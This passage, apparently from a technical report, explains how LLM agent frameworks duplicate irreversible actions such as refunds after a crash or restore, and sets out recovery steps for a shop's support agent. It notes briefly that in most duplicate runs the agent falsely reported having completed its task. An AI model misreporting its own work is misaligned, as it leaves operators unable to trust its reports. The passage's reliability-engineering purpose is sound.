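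In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, this program produced no duplicates, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. The lookup was essential for recovery. Without it, the program still avoided duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. With only a key, a shop would avoid issuing a second refund but would not know whether the first had gone through.

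The full program handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. That should matter little for a support agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the model. More importantly, Xu replayed saved model responses, so the tests did not cover a model that changes its request after a crash.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined idempotency keys with a check of the service before each retry. At the highest fault rate in a simulated customer task, this reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20%. However, their formula for the key includes the time period, so a program that recalculates the key after a long outage could get a different one. Saving the key is safer. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) also requires the program to reject an old identifier that arrives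 with new content.

### Returning the old result or starting a new branch

ACRFence is designed for requests that the model has rewritten. It would log every irreversible tool call and, after a restore, use a separate language model to compare each new call with the log. If only incidental details such as a reference number had changed, it would return the recorded result without repeating the action. If the amount or recipient had changed, it would block the call and require an explicit new branch (a separate continuation of the task). It would also warn an agent that was about to reuse a spent credential.

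Zheng and colleagues proposed this system but did not build it. The model that compares requests could misjudge one or be misled by text written to deceive it. The shop permits only one automatic refund per ticket, so its proxy can avoid that risk by using the ticket number to recognise a repeat, however the agent words the request.

### A contract for resuming

The framework itself should also follow clear rules when it resumes. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposed a contract in August 2026 with six requirements:

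- Work continues from the last recorded state.
- Each action happens at most once on a branch.
- A new answer on a new branch produces the outcome for that answer.
- The framework rejects invalid state instead of saving it.
- An approval works only once.
- The same saved records always lead to the same recovery decision.

Khan tested five frameworks. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a pause for human approval, but it did after a crash. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore skips completed work, yet a completed step ran again. CrewAI's saved total still looked correct because the framework had rebuilt it from the beginning, so only an outside log revealed the duplicate. pydantic-graph couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step, which prevented duplicates but left the task unfinished.

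LangGraph also let several processes use one approval at the same time. When 16 processes resumed the same paused task at once, the approved action happened 16 times in all ten runs. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it can act. When two processes competed, only one acted in each of ten runs, even when they were on different machines. An earlier version of the repair made the claim while saving the approval, and rejected the second process only after its action had happened.

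If the reply to a refund request is lost, the shop can't tell from the contract what happened to the refund, so Khan also relies on an idempotency key at the service.

### Other ways a restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues looked beyond repeated actions. They ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five systems, restored one checkpoint per run, and looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example for the support agent | Share of 1,735 runs |
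|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state | Its messages return, but its working file does not | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different moments | Its notes say it checked a file, but the restored file is an earlier version | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A colleague has already refunded the order | 11.4% |
| The agent makes a different choice | It offers a replacement instead of a refund | 67.7% |
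| The checkpoint lacks an action that happened | It has no record of its own refund | 2.3% |

These figures include failures that could change a task's result, even if they caused no harm. The last row is low mainly because few of the tasks changed anything on an outside service, whereas the support agent makes such changes on most refund tickets.

Wu and colleagues also showed in LangGraph that restoring an agent could make it pay twice under one approval. The agent made a payment and fetched its receipt in the same step, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint only after both. When fetching the receipt failed, the restored agent still had the approval and paid again. Saving a checkpoint between the two would leave less time for a failure to cause a second payment, but the agent could still crash after paying and before that checkpoint was saved.

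The shop should restore all parts of the agent from the same moment and recheck any outside facts before acting. Its checkpoints should also contain exact dates and charge IDs. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in saved state, such as "now" and "this task", whose meaning could change after a restore.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it handles well | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
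| Key created and saved outside the model | Exact repeats, including requests still on their way | Rewritten requests, unless the program can recognise them |
| Checking the service before a retry | Lost replies | Requests still on their way |
| Returning the logged result or requiring a new branch | Rewritten requests and reused tokens | Errors by the comparing model; nobody has tested the design |
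| Contract for resuming, with a shared claim | Repeated steps and approvals used by several processes | Lost replies from outside services |

The shop needs a saved key, a check at Stripe, and a log that returns old results to the agent. If more than one process can resume a ticket, the shop should also use a shared claim.

### Restoring the support agent after the crash

The proxy has to prepare before it sends any refund. It reserves the ticket's single refund and saves the charge ID, the amount and a new idempotency key in the effect record. If the agent crashes before the email, the harness and proxy can then follow these steps:

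1. End the old process and claim the ticket in a shared database, so that only one copy of the agent can resume it.

2. Restore the agent's messages and files from one checkpoint. Leave the proxy's effect records, refund totals and used approvals as they are. Give the agent a new session token, and check that nobody has revoked its grant.

3. Before the model runs, find out what happened to the refund:

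| What the proxy finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Stripe's refund ID, in the effect record or in Stripe's own records | Mark the refund complete |
| A definite refusal from Stripe | Record the reason and pass the ticket to staff |
| No clear result, but a saved key that Stripe still recognises | Send the saved request again, unchanged and with the same key |
| No clear result and no usable key | Do not send it again; keep the $10 in the agent's totals and ask staff to settle the matter with Stripe |

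The third row applies only after an ordinary crash. If the shop has shut the agent down because of a leak or misuse, nobody should resend the request. A service may also delete old keys, so the proxy must check the key's age before resending the request.

4. Add the confirmed result to the agent's context, so that it continues from the email. If the agent requests the refund anyway, the proxy returns the recorded result. If it requests a different amount or charge for the same ticket, the proxy refuses and alerts staff.

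5. Check the outbox and the mail provider's log before sending the email. If neither settles whether the first one went out, send one that quotes the refund ID. A second confirmation may puzzle the customer, but it costs far less than a second refund. If the refund is still unknown, tell the customer that the shop is checking it.

6. Update the customer's record from "refund pending" to "refunded" once Stripe has confirmed the refund, and close the ticket after the email has gone out.

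7. Compare Stripe's records with the effect record. The agent's own report isn't enough, because in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

The shop should rehearse this in Stripe's test account by stopping the agent at three points: before the proxy sends the refund, before Stripe's reply arrives, and before the email goes out. It should use a partial refund, because Stripe would reject a second full refund and so hide the fault. Each run should end with one refund and one email.
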